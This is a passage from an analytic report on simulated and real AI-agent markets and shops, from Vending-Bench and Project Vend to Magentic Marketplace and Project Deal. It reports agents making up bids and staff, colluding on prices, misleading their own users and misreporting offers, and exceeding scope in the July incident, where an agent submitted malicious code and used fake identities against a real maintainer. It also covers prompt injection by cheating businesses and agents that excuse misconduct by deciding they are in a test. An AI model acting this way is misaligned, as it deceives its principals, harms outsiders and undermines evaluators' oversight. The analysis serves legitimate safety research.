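Rerunning the simulation after every change is harder here than in a pricing market. A 15-day run takes up about a third of a six-week forecast period before it produces a result. Owners also don't all upgrade on the same day, so old and new versions will interact in combinations that neither season included. Once a developer withdraws a model, nobody can repeat the original run exactly. Akkil and colleagues plan to name the closest available successor in such cases, but they have not reported how much their numbers varied between runs. If the successor produces a different crime rate, the difference could therefore reflect a real change in behaviour or ordinary variation between runs.

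## Tools and real consequences: a simulated shop, a real shop and agents that suspect a test

A simulation with the right mix of models can still mislead if its tools, customers and suppliers respond differently from real ones. Shopkeeping is one of the few areas where this world error can be examined, because Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, first had models run a simulated vending machine and then had them run real ones.

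### A vending machine in software

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine with twelve slots and a $2 daily operating fee. The agent could search the web, email suppliers, check its stock and balance, and keep notes. A second agent stood in for the person who would fill the machine, collect the cash and change the prices. Each tool call advanced the simulated clock by five minutes to five hours. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row.

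When the agent emailed a wholesaler, GPT-4o wrote the reply, using information about the real company from the web. The software simulated customers using only a formula. GPT-4o estimated each product's usual price, its normal sales and how strongly buyers react to price, and the software then adjusted daily sales for the weekday, the month, the weather and the variety of products on offer.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, averaging $2,218 in cash and stock over five runs. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged $907 and GPT-4o $335, while the one person who tried the task reached $844 in five hours. Those scores are out of date, but the failures are still instructive. In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent thought its orders had arrived before they had, failed to stock the machine and searched for a support team that did not exist. It then declared the business closed and, when the $2 fee kept leaving its account,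 tried to contact the FBI.

Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between the breakdowns and the moment when the agent's memory filled up. Memory would otherwise be the obvious explanation, because the agent could read only the most recent part of its history.

### A refrigerator in an office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first real shop, which consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for checkout in the company's San Francisco office. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, managed it for about a month in spring 2025. Claudius could search the web, keep notes, set prices and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. Its emails went only to Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the shelves for an hourly fee and, without telling Claudius, acted as the wholesalers. The supplier emails were therefore staged, much as in the simulation,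 but the money, goods and customers were real.

The shop lost money. Claudius ignored an offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and for a time told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It also gave discount codes to people who pressed for them. An employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but offered them again within days.

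At the end of March, Claudius invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee. The next morning it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It recovered only after it noticed that the date was 1 April and made up a meeting where someone had explained the confusion as a prank.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) shows that this shop's problems were typical. By then the company had seven machines, running on six models, in the offices of AI and related firms, and total sales had passed $14,000. No agent had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in. One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. It also offered a Tesla Cybertruck for $1 during a "happy hour", then asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the orders.

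For a second phase of Project Vend, the partners upgraded Claudius to Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. They gave it a customer database, a web browser and a display of each item's cost, but a human still had to approve purchases. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic credits much of the improvement to a rule that made Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. But customers had also grown tired of bargaining, so its results would probably have improved somewhat without any upgrade.

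The partners also added a chief executive, an agent called Seymour Cash, to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Cash and the agent it managed sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". Both ran on the same underlying model, which Anthropic suggests is why they shared so many blind spots. Clothius, an agent that designed and ordered merchandise, was more useful, probably because its job was clearly separate.

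Customers who wanted to fool the agents still could. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, a type of deal US law has banned since 1958. Claudius also announced that a member of staff had become chief executive, relying only on one employee's unsupported claim about a vote. A machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom did worse. It started with $1,000, and Futurism reports that it went broke after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

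Andon Labs has since moved on to larger businesses. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a San Francisco boutique run by an agent called Luna that handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers (Axios, *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026). The store has a $100,000 budget and a three-year lease, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna hired staff successfully but made mistakes with their schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. The headline of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) suggests that some of these were for candles. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. By June, Andon Labs was also running cafés, each with a lead agent directing others that handled purchasing, customers and deliveries (Fortune, 2026).

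### Which failures the simulation had shown

The table compares failures in the real shops with the 2025 simulation. The explanations in the last column are inferences from the two setups.

| Failure in a real shop | Seen in the 2025 simulation? | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Losing track of events, then panicking | Yes | Both agents worked for weeks with partial records and sometimes got no answer |
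| Ordering and stocking badly | Yes | Both had to match orders, storage and shelves |
| Giving away discounts and goods | No | Simulated customers could not talk |
| Making up staff or tools to satisfy a questioner | No | No customer asked the agent anything |
| Accepting false claims and illegal deals | No | No customer tried to trick the agent, and the software contained no laws |
| Scheduling workers badly | No | An obedient second agent replaced human staff |

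The simulation was most successful at forecasting breakdowns, and the simulated and real breakdowns share more than a general loss of coherence. In the simulation, Sonnet's collapse got worse as it appealed to a support team that could not reply. In one of Andon Labs' real businesses, the chief-executive agent filled its notes with talk of a "nuclear payment" crisis after staff had been slow to respond to refund requests. Silence from humans may therefore trigger breakdowns, and developers could test for this directly.

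Discounts are the clearest example of a problem that Vending-Bench failed to predict. Its customers are simulated by a formula, so they buy less when prices rise but never argue for a lower price, and the agent had no opportunity to be too generous. Anthropic suspects that training as a helpful assistant made Claudius too willing to please, a tendency Smallville's villagers had already shown in 2023. Smallville kept no shop accounts, but it gave better warning of this problem than Vending-Bench did because its characters talked to one another.

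The simulation also overestimated profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained about $1,700 on average in the simulated shop, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost money in the real office shop. This comparison reflects differences between the models as well as between the shops, but a newer model would normally be expected to do better.

In the office shop, Anthropic's employees began trying to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they could chat with it, and Andon Labs concedes that such customers may make the test less realistic. These customers probably exaggerate the danger for a neighbourhood store, but they may be a better guide to a deployed agent ecosystem, where a shopping agent saves its principal money whenever it negotiates a lower price.

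Some simulated failures still have no real counterpart. Project Vend could not show whether Claudius would fall for dishonest suppliers, because Andon Labs played the suppliers, or whether Claudius would fix prices, because it had no competitors. Newer simulations include dishonest suppliers and competitors.

### Rival agents and better customers

*Vending-Bench 2* lasts a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers and delivery problems. Andon Labs revised the simulation using lessons from real deployments, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Even good agents fall far short of the roughly $63,000 that a strong human strategy could earn. In a ranking that Andon Labs presented at the AI Engineer World's Fair in 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 came first, ahead of GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5, on a chart that ended at $10,000.

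Newer models do not always do better. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as its predecessor, and in one run paid more than $9,000 for a worthless "membership". It did much better when set to reason less. Andon Labs suspects that long reasoning filled the agent's working memory, so the scaffold had to compress its history more often. If so, memory matters more than it seemed to in 2025.

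In *Vending-Bench Arena*, several agents run competing vending machines and can email and trade with one another, which makes it a small simulated society. Claude Opus 5, competing against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, set the record in August 2026 with an average final balance of $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) notes that it made up supplier bids in the process. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

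The agents had instructions to do whatever it takes to maximise their balance after a year, so these results need the same caution as those from Emergence World.

*AutoVend*, published in October 2026, improves a different part of the simulation. It has no rival agents. Instead, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoVend*, had one agent manage 20 machines for 180 simulated days, with a shared warehouse, 1,372 possible products and a charge of 35 yuan for each visit to a machine. They based the customers on six months of sales records from 99 real machines. A product's appeal at a given machine is

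$$w = b \cdot F^{0.5} \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{q}{5}\right) \cdot \left(\frac{p}{\bar{p}}\right)^{-\varepsilon} \cdot E$$

where $b$ is its basic popularity there, $F$ the share of the machine that is full, $q$ the number of units on the shelf, $p$ the price, $\bar{p}$ the usual price and $E$ the effect of weather and holidays. The exponent $\varepsilon$ lies between 2.4 and 3.5 depending on the type of site, so charging 10% above the usual price reduces a product's appeal by 20% to 28%.

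Shi and colleagues checked the formula against eight weeks of sales that they had not used to build it. It reproduced total sales at 67 machines to within 0.7%. For individual machines, its weekly errors added up to 47% of sales, compared with 56% for projecting the average of the previous four weeks. This directly tests part of the world error, which few other simulations do. However, the simulated customers can't ask for a discount. Shi and colleagues also chose the price exponents themselves and did not test them, so a good pricing strategy in AutoVend might fail with real buyers.

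Each agent started with 40,000 yuan. A simple program that followed fixed stocking rules finished with 211,000.

| Manager | Average final assets, in thousands of yuan |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 |
| Fixed rules | 211 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 |
| Kimi K3 | 92 |

All 15 model runs (three for each model) ended with more money than they had started with, so ordinary bad management seems to have replaced total collapse. Sonnet's machines were completely empty on a quarter of site-days. In one run, a Kimi agent ordered 80 more units of a product that had not sold for weeks, although 2,158 were already in the warehouse. A GLM agent corrected four impossible deliveries on day 163 and tried the same four again on day 168. Claudius had similarly gone back to discounts, which suggests that failing to retain corrections is a weakness of the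 agents rather than of one environment.

### How an agent recognises a test

Making the simulated customers more realistic will not remove the world error if agents still suspect that the customers are fake. A model can recognize that it is being tested even when it cannot name the experiment.

An agent's tools can reveal that it is in a simulation. Opus 4.8 noticed that the Arena had a tool for reporting unfair behaviour, reasoned that nothing there forbade coordinating prices, and raised the price of its main drinks by about 34%. Other possible clues are a clock that jumps by hours after a single action and suppliers who reply only when a new day begins.

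Researchers mainly use three methods to measure whether a model recognises a test. They can search its written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. They can ask the model, although the question may itself raise the suspicion. They can also change the evidence, for instance by stating that a person in the scenario is real, and check whether the model behaves differently, but this works only if the model believes the statement.

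A model's ability to recognize a test matters most when researchers want to know whether it *will* do something harmful. *Investigating models for misalignment*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, separates this question from whether the model *can* do it. An agent that breaks into a simulated network has shown the skill whether or not it believed the network was real, but one that refuses may have done so because it suspected that someone was watching.

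Claude Fable 5 shows why the effect is hard to isolate. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes the model calling price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run, it considered a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". Elsewhere it reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were simulated. Yet it refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so. A model that simply behaved worse whenever it thought nobody was real would have had no reason to refuse. The remarks about simulation may therefore be excuses for things the model would have done anyway.

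In separate business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap that large would appear about one time in ten, so these results do not firmly establish that Fable 5 colludes more.

Good behaviour can also depend on whether an agent recognises a test. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 tended to decline unethical actions because it expected a penalty, whereas the older Sonnet 4.5 had written about ethics and integrity. Refusals that depend on an expected penalty are weak evidence of how agents would behave in a real market where nobody checks.

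### The incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AISI was testing whether agents could retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. The agents also had access to the real internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, some of them took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to try to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

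AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). These rates do not transfer to ordinary use because AISI had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards and not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe that the intended solution did not exist, though agents sometimes behaved the same way with correct instructions.

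The nine runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and files it had left behind. AISI had set up separate tests of single agents, but the agents briefly interacted as a group on a real platform.

A model that wrongly believes it is in a simulation can take actions with real consequences. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four earlier cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had left a connection open. The models' actions would have been acceptable in the world described to them. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for further cases and found none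 of similar severity, so such accidents seem rare, although most of the agents in those transcripts probably had no internet connection to misuse.

The other set comes from AISI (2026), which tried to push belief in the opposite direction. In October it published the results of replaying the July scenario in a simulated copy. Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real person with no part in the test did not lower the rate of attack. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) adds that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and justified this with invalid arguments. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar results, though less prominently.

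The model's belief about whether the situation was real may have had little influence on what it did. Or the model may not have believed the warning, and it would have been right, since the replay was a simulation. Its answers to direct questions favour the first explanation, but they may not match what it assumes while working on a task. The original incident is harder to dismiss because the maintainer was real.

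In its own investigation, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic treats the conduct as a severe form of dishonesty. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, likewise stresses the fake identities as well as the code. Neither investigation excuses the model on the ground that it may have thought it was in a test.

### What a suspicious agent's behaviour is worth as evidence

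In the replay, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 but said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or test recognition explains the improvement. This matters for a forecast because an improvement from better training should carry over to deployment, but one from test recognition might not.

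A short calculation (not taken from either investigation) shows how much recognition could hide. Suppose a model recognises the test in a share $t$ of runs and misbehaves at rate $b_{\text{test}}$ in those runs and $b_{\text{real}}$ in the others. The overall rate that researchers observe is

$$b = t \, b_{\text{test}} + (1-t) \, b_{\text{real}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad b_{\text{real}} \le \frac{b}{1-t}$$

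If a model attacks in 2% of runs and recognises the test in 80% of them, it could be attacking in up to 10% of the runs it believes are real, because all its attacks could fall in the remaining 20%. If it recognises the test in 95% of runs, the limit rises to 40%. The same low rate of misbehaviour therefore becomes less informative as models get better at spotting tests.

Measuring $b_{\text{real}}$ only from runs in which the model never mentions a test may give the wrong answer, because the model may have recognised the test in some of them without saying so. These runs may also differ from the rest in other ways. If a model like Fable 5 mentions the simulation mainly to excuse bad behaviour, the runs without such remarks will show better behaviour than deployment would. Changing the evidence at random, as in AISI's replay, avoids this second problem.

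Good behaviour gives much weaker reassurance when an agent has recognised that it is in a simulation, but bad behaviour keeps more of its value as evidence. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The July incident supports them, since it shows that an agent can also believe real people are simulated and act on that belief. If a simulated agent lies to suppliers it considers fake, that is therefore some warning that it may lie to real ones, though perhaps at a quite different rate.

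Deployed agents may also mistake real work for a test. Real work includes strange requests, empty inboxes and customers who seem to be joking, and developers increasingly train and test models in artificial environments that contain the same things. A purchasing agent that receives an absurd order could conclude that it is being tested and that ignoring the rules will hurt nobody. Forecasters would miss this risk if they removed every sign of artificiality from their simulations, so they also need runs in which a realistic task gives the agent some reason to doubt that it is real.

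## Incentives and principals: simulated markets and agents trading for real people

When an agent in AutoVend or Emergence World goes broke, no real person loses money. A deployed agent has a principal who keeps the profit or bears the loss and can change what the agent does, as many owners seem to have done on Moltbook. Trade is a good place to examine how much having a principal matters, because Microsoft has simulated a market in which agents buy for customers, and Anthropic has run one in which agents sold real people's belongings.

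### Assigned goals and real wishes

Researchers usually put a simulated customer's goal in the agent's prompt. In Microsoft's market, a customer, Alice Babel, wants a crispy flautas plate, priced at $10.99, from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. Her agent must find the cheapest restaurant that offers all of this. Alice has no other wishes, never changes her mind and can't complain about the food. According to *When Agents Shop for You* (2026), most research on buyer and seller agents similarly gives them explicit limits, such as a budget, and scores them on whether they keep to those limits.

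Real principals leave things out, sometimes because they don't know what they want until they see the options. They correct the agent halfway through, complain afterwards, and may have to pay for something they would never have bought themselves. A little notation separates the two ways in which an agent can let them down. Let $U$ be the real value of a deal to the principal, $d^*$ the best deal available, $\hat{d}$ the best deal according to the written instructions, and $d$ the deal the agent makes. Then

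$$U(d^*) - U(d) = \underbrace{U(d^*) - U(\hat{d})}_{\text{instruction loss}} + \underbrace{U(\hat{d}) - U(d)}_{\text{execution loss}}$$

This split is meant to help compare the studies and does not come from any of them. If researchers define a customer's wishes as whatever is written in the prompt, the instruction loss is zero by definition, and the simulation measures only how well the agent carries out its instructions.

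Much of what a person wants can be lost in the instructions they give an agent. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra had people write instructions for agents that bought and sold on their behalf. The outcomes varied at least as much as when people bargained with each other directly. Who wrote an agent's instructions mattered as much as the information and code the agents shared, and often more. The researchers call the skill of getting an agent to pursue one's own aims "machine fluency", and some people had much more of it than others. A simulation in which one research team writes every prompt leaves out this source of inequality.

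### Magentic Marketplace

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, describe Microsoft's simulated market, whose software anyone can download and modify. One group of agents represents customers and another represents businesses. A purchase has four steps:

1. The customer's agent searches, and the market returns a list of businesses with short descriptions.
2. The agent sends messages to some of them to ask about prices, menus or parking.
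3. A business's agent answers and can send a formal offer that lists items, quantities and prices.
4. The customer's agent pays for one of the offers, which completes the deal.

Both kinds of agent can also check for new messages. Businesses cannot search for customers, so the customer's agent always makes the first contact.

The researchers generated all the customers and businesses. The smaller market had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The businesses were either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as live music.

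If customer $i$ completes transaction $j$, the customer's gain is

$$U_{ij} = V_i \times F_{ij} - P_j$$

where $P_j$ is the price, $F_{ij}$ is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for and 0 otherwise, and $V_i$ is the value of having the request met, which the researchers set at twice the average price of the items. Suppose an order costs $10 on average, so that $V_i$ is $20. A customer who pays $9 at a restaurant that meets every requirement gains $11. One who pays $8 at a restaurant without the requested live music loses $8, as if the meal were worthless. The market's score, consumer welfare, is the sum of these gains and losses over all completed purchases. It ignores the businesses' profits.

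#### Search and choice

With ideal search, which gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible welfare. The proprietary models did worse with a more realistic search, where agents had to write their own queries and read the results ten at a time, but they still did better than a buyer who picks the cheapest business with the right items and ignores the extras. Among the open models, GPT-OSS-20b beat GPT-4o in the restaurant market under both kinds of search. Qwen3-14b did badly throughout, sometimes stopping before paying and sometimes buying far too much.

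Longer lists of search results led to worse purchases. When the first search returned 100 businesses instead of three, welfare fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may have hurt its performance. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many the search returned. Gemini contacted more as the list grew, but this did not improve its results. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents with longer lists talk to more unsuitable businesses and then accept an early offer from one of them.

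#### The first offer

The most striking result was that agents across all models chose the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and the third rarely. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of being first at 10- to 30-fold. In the mildest case, GPT-4.1 hiring contractors, the advantage was 4.5-fold, with the first offer chosen 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. In some conditions GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time.

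How much customers lose is less clear. In a companion test of whether agents favour businesses listed first in the search results, the three businesses were identical. If their offers were identical too, the customer lost nothing by accepting the first one, and saved time. The test would then show that agents don't wait to compare offers, but not how much worse an offer they would accept to avoid waiting. A business could still conclude, as Bansal and colleagues fear, that a faster reply is worth more than a better or cheaper meal.

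#### Manipulation

The researchers also let some businesses cheat in their descriptions. These businesses used fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors, and weaker and stronger forms of prompt injection (text disguised as an instruction to the agent that reads it). In the stronger form, a business announced an emergency and claimed that rival restaurants were closed or under investigation by the FBI.

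Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly every tactic. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, although the stronger prompt injection sometimes worked on Gemini. With GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20b and the small model Qwen3-4B, prompt injection often diverted all payments to the cheating business, and ordinary marketing tricks also raised its income.

### Newer models in simulated bargaining

All of these models are now more than a year old, but some of the weaknesses have outlasted them. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an audit of AI shopping agents from October, found a strong bias towards whichever options came first. In Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (2026), published in May, buyers' agents on newer models bargained over a single product with a seller's agent. If the buyer would pay at most $b$ and the seller would accept no less than $s$, a deal at price $p$ scores

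$$\frac{b - p}{b - s}$$

for the buyer. With limits of $100 and $60, for example, a price of $98 scores 0.05. Agents on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash closed nearly every deal, with scores close to zero. Telling GPT-5.4 explicitly to push for the best outcome for its user added only 0.12.

The poor prices these three models got may be due to the buyer's position. The seller always made the first offer, at a price above the buyer's limit, and this may have pulled the final price upwards. Carelessness doesn't explain the prices, because the models usually bargained diligently. A stronger opponent doesn't explain them either, because the seller always ran on Gemini 3 Flash, and Gemini buyers did badly against it too. A fair test of the models would need to let buyers open half of the negotiations.

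### Project Deal

*Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 market in which Claude agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 employees in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Each employee had a $100 budget and afterwards received a gift card for that amount, plus their sales and minus their purchases. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, what prices they would accept and how their agent should behave, and the answers became the agent's instructions. One employee asked for "an exasperated cowboy down on his luck", and the agent played that character throughout.

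The agents then traded on Slack, haggling in ordinary language. Software picked agents at random to post an item, make an offer or close a deal. The employees they represented could not intervene or approve purchases. The agents listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees met to exchange the goods.

Anthropic ran four versions of this market in parallel. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Only one of the all-Opus versions led to real exchanges, and the employees did not know which one it was until they had answered a survey about all four.

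#### What a stronger model was worth

In the mixed markets, people with Opus agents completed about two more deals than people with Haiku agents. The same item sold for $3.64 more on average when Opus was selling it. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when an Opus agent was selling it and $38 when a Haiku agent was, with the same buyer and seller. Opus agents were also seven percentage points more likely to sell a given item, but this difference was not quite statistically significant.

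Anthropic separated the buyer's model from the seller's with a regression over all 782 deals in the four markets. In simplified form,

$$\text{price} = \text{item} + \text{market} + 2.68 \times [\text{Opus sells}] - 2.45 \times [\text{Opus buys}]$$

in dollars, where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if not. The first two terms allow for some items being worth more and for differences between the four markets. The median price was $12, so the effects are substantial.

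The coefficients also imply that an upgrade pays only if the other side doesn't upgrade as well. When both move from Haiku to Opus, the price changes by just 23 cents. Most of what a seller gains from a better agent therefore comes from the buyer, though the additional deals may benefit both. (This is a reading of Anthropic's figures, and the company does not make the point.)

One of Anthropic's other comparisons probably exaggerates Opus's advantage. Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. In the regression, the buyer's model accounts for only $2.45 of that $5.55 gap, so much of the gap may reflect which items were sold. Anthropic acknowledges that even the regression may overstate the effect if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in this result because it sells both models and charges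 more for the stronger one.

#### What the participants noticed

People rated deals by Opus and Haiku as almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 is even-handed. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents did not notice their disadvantage.

The fairness ratings support this better than the rankings do. With only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate preference. Participants also judged the results for themselves, whereas a principal who has only the agent's report would probably find a bad deal harder to spot.

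In Project Deal, asking an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on whether items sold or at what price. This seems to conflict with the finding by Imas and colleagues that who writes the instructions matters a great deal. The difference may be because Claude interviewed every employee in Project Deal and so gathered similar information from each, whereas people in the other experiment wrote their own instructions. An interview may therefore help people who are bad at instructing agents.

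It did not prevent all instruction loss. One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The agent had judged his taste correctly, but nobody had told it that he didn't need a second snowboard.

### The simulated forecasts against the real market

One can treat Bansal and colleagues' results as forecasts and check them against Project Deal, though the researchers made no predictions about it. Zhu, Sun and colleagues did set out to forecast markets of this kind in *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), in which pairs of agents bargained over real consumer products. Anthropic considers its own findings on how model size affects bargaining similar to theirs.

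| Result in simulation | Could Project Deal test it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can find, negotiate and complete purchases | Yes | 186 deals among 69 agents |
| Stronger models bargain better | Yes, with two Claude models | Opus agents got better prices as buyers and as sellers |
| The first offer usually wins | Only from its logs; Anthropic gives no figures on the order of offers | Unknown, though rival bids pushed one ruby above its asking price |
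| More options lead to worse purchases | No; Anthropic did not vary the number of options | Unknown |
| Fake claims and hidden instructions divert money | No; the traders were colleagues and the market was not adversarial | Unknown |
| Buyers' agents give away nearly all the available gain | Not directly; the published results don't divide the gain between buyer and seller | People rated the deals as fair to both sides |
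| Instructions to push harder help a little | Partly; some employees asked for aggressive bargaining | No significant effect |

Project Deal therefore confirms the two least surprising forecasts. No one has yet tested the more alarming forecasts, about speed, choice and manipulation, in a market with real owners and goods.

Bansal and colleagues measure gains against a value they assigned to each customer, while Anthropic measures deals, prices and opinions, because nobody knows exactly what a lamp or a snowboard was worth to its new owner. By the formula in Magentic Marketplace, the second snowboard would count as a complete success if it matched the request and sold at the right price. The simulated restaurants could also sell the same dish repeatedly, while most of the employees' belongings were single second-hand items for which several buyers might compete. This difference alone could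 make the first offer less decisive in Anthropic's market.

Even Project Deal was partly a simulation. Its comparison between Opus and Haiku comes from the two mixed markets, where no goods changed hands. Unlike Magentic Marketplace, those markets were based on real people's wishes and belongings, but people only carried out deals between Opus agents.

### Principals who stay involved

Employees in Project Deal had no say once trading began, an arrangement Anthropic does not recommend for real use. A person who can watch and interrupt may change how the agent behaves. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 11,200 simulated negotiations across seven bargaining games and eight models. In one condition, the agent had a written description of what its user wanted. In another, it had to ask a simulated user, who could answer during the negotiation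 and had to approve the final deal.

Agents with a user obtained 13.7% more on average than agents without one. They made smaller concessions and presented a flexible wish as a fixed demand in 17.4% of negotiations, compared with 2.9% for agents without a user. In one case, the user described a figure as a target and warned the agent not to invent a stricter limit, but the agent then told the other side that the figure was non-negotiable.

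Agents also misled people more. The share that gave the other side false information, made up urgency or offered terms outside the negotiation rose from 2.6% to 5.5%. In 14.3% of negotiations, the agent misled or wrongly pressured its own user, for instance by misreporting an offer. This rate is necessarily zero when agents have no user, so the increase is partly a matter of definition. The differences between models are more informative: the rate was 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra, the lowest, and 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the highest.

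The gain in payout and the misleading of users had different causes. When the user replied to everything with a phrase such as "I'll leave it to you", the gain disappeared, but agents still misled their users in 8.6% of negotiations. Misleading users also had practically no correlation with the outcome. A simulation that scores only the final price would miss this behaviour, and one that replaces the user with a written description would never give the agent a chance to misreport.

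The users in these experiments were also language models, all running on GPT-5.6 Terra. Real people may be vaguer, more suspicious or absent for a day.

### The Agent Village

People stayed involved in the Agent Village, a June 2026 experiment at Edge Esmeralda, a month-long gathering in Healdsburg, California. Its organisers expected personal agents to show things that a simulation cannot, because the agents' owners would share meals and live with the consequences. Their plan, published before the event (Edge Esmeralda, 2026), predicted that agents would introduce people who would not otherwise have met, and that some agents would adopt strategies their owners would not endorse.

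The organisers' account, Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened*, describes 239 agents, each with its own memory and tools. Owners messaged their agents on Telegram, at first mainly to ask about dinner and events. A service called Index Network looked for people who might want to meet and had their agents discuss each match before telling the owners.

The service identified 9,688 possible connections from 505 wishes people had expressed, ranging from selling a spare bottle of milk to finding a partner. It put 572 suggestions to the owners, and both sides accepted 147 of them. The agents and the service screened out 94% of the possible connections, and people turned down or ignored about three quarters of the rest.

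"Accepted" means that the two people began chatting. Huxiu's *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026) reports 147 meetings in person, which the organisers do not claim. Their account describes people who met in person, but it does not say how many did or compare them with people who had no active agent. The prediction about new connections is therefore plausible but unproven.

Owners contributed much that a simulated customer lacks. About twenty wrote their own negotiating rules for their agents without anyone suggesting it. Some found that their agents had made up personal details or credited them with ideas they had never had. Others built new places for the agents to meet, including a forum where agents published 469 posts. Huxiu reports that one agent there planned to package the discussions and earn money from them, and other agents argued against it. A researcher who fixed the agents' goals and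 surroundings in advance would have seen little of this.

In the village, agents that were each trying to help their owners also used up the credits they all shared for running the models, and suggested more promising conversations than people had time for. Neither market was designed to reveal this kind of problem. Measuring how well each agent serves its own principal, as Magentic Marketplace does, would not detect it, because an agent can score well while using up what the others need.

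Residents created 82 agent personas, called Sims, with values and a speaking style, to judge 35 funding proposals. Each Sim estimated how much good additional money would do for each proposal, and a program combined these estimates to distribute $10,000 of public money in ten rounds. The owners did not confirm the final decisions. One owner said their Sim voted much as they would have, while another corrected a vote. These comments are encouraging but are little evidence of how well the other 80 Sims represented their owners.

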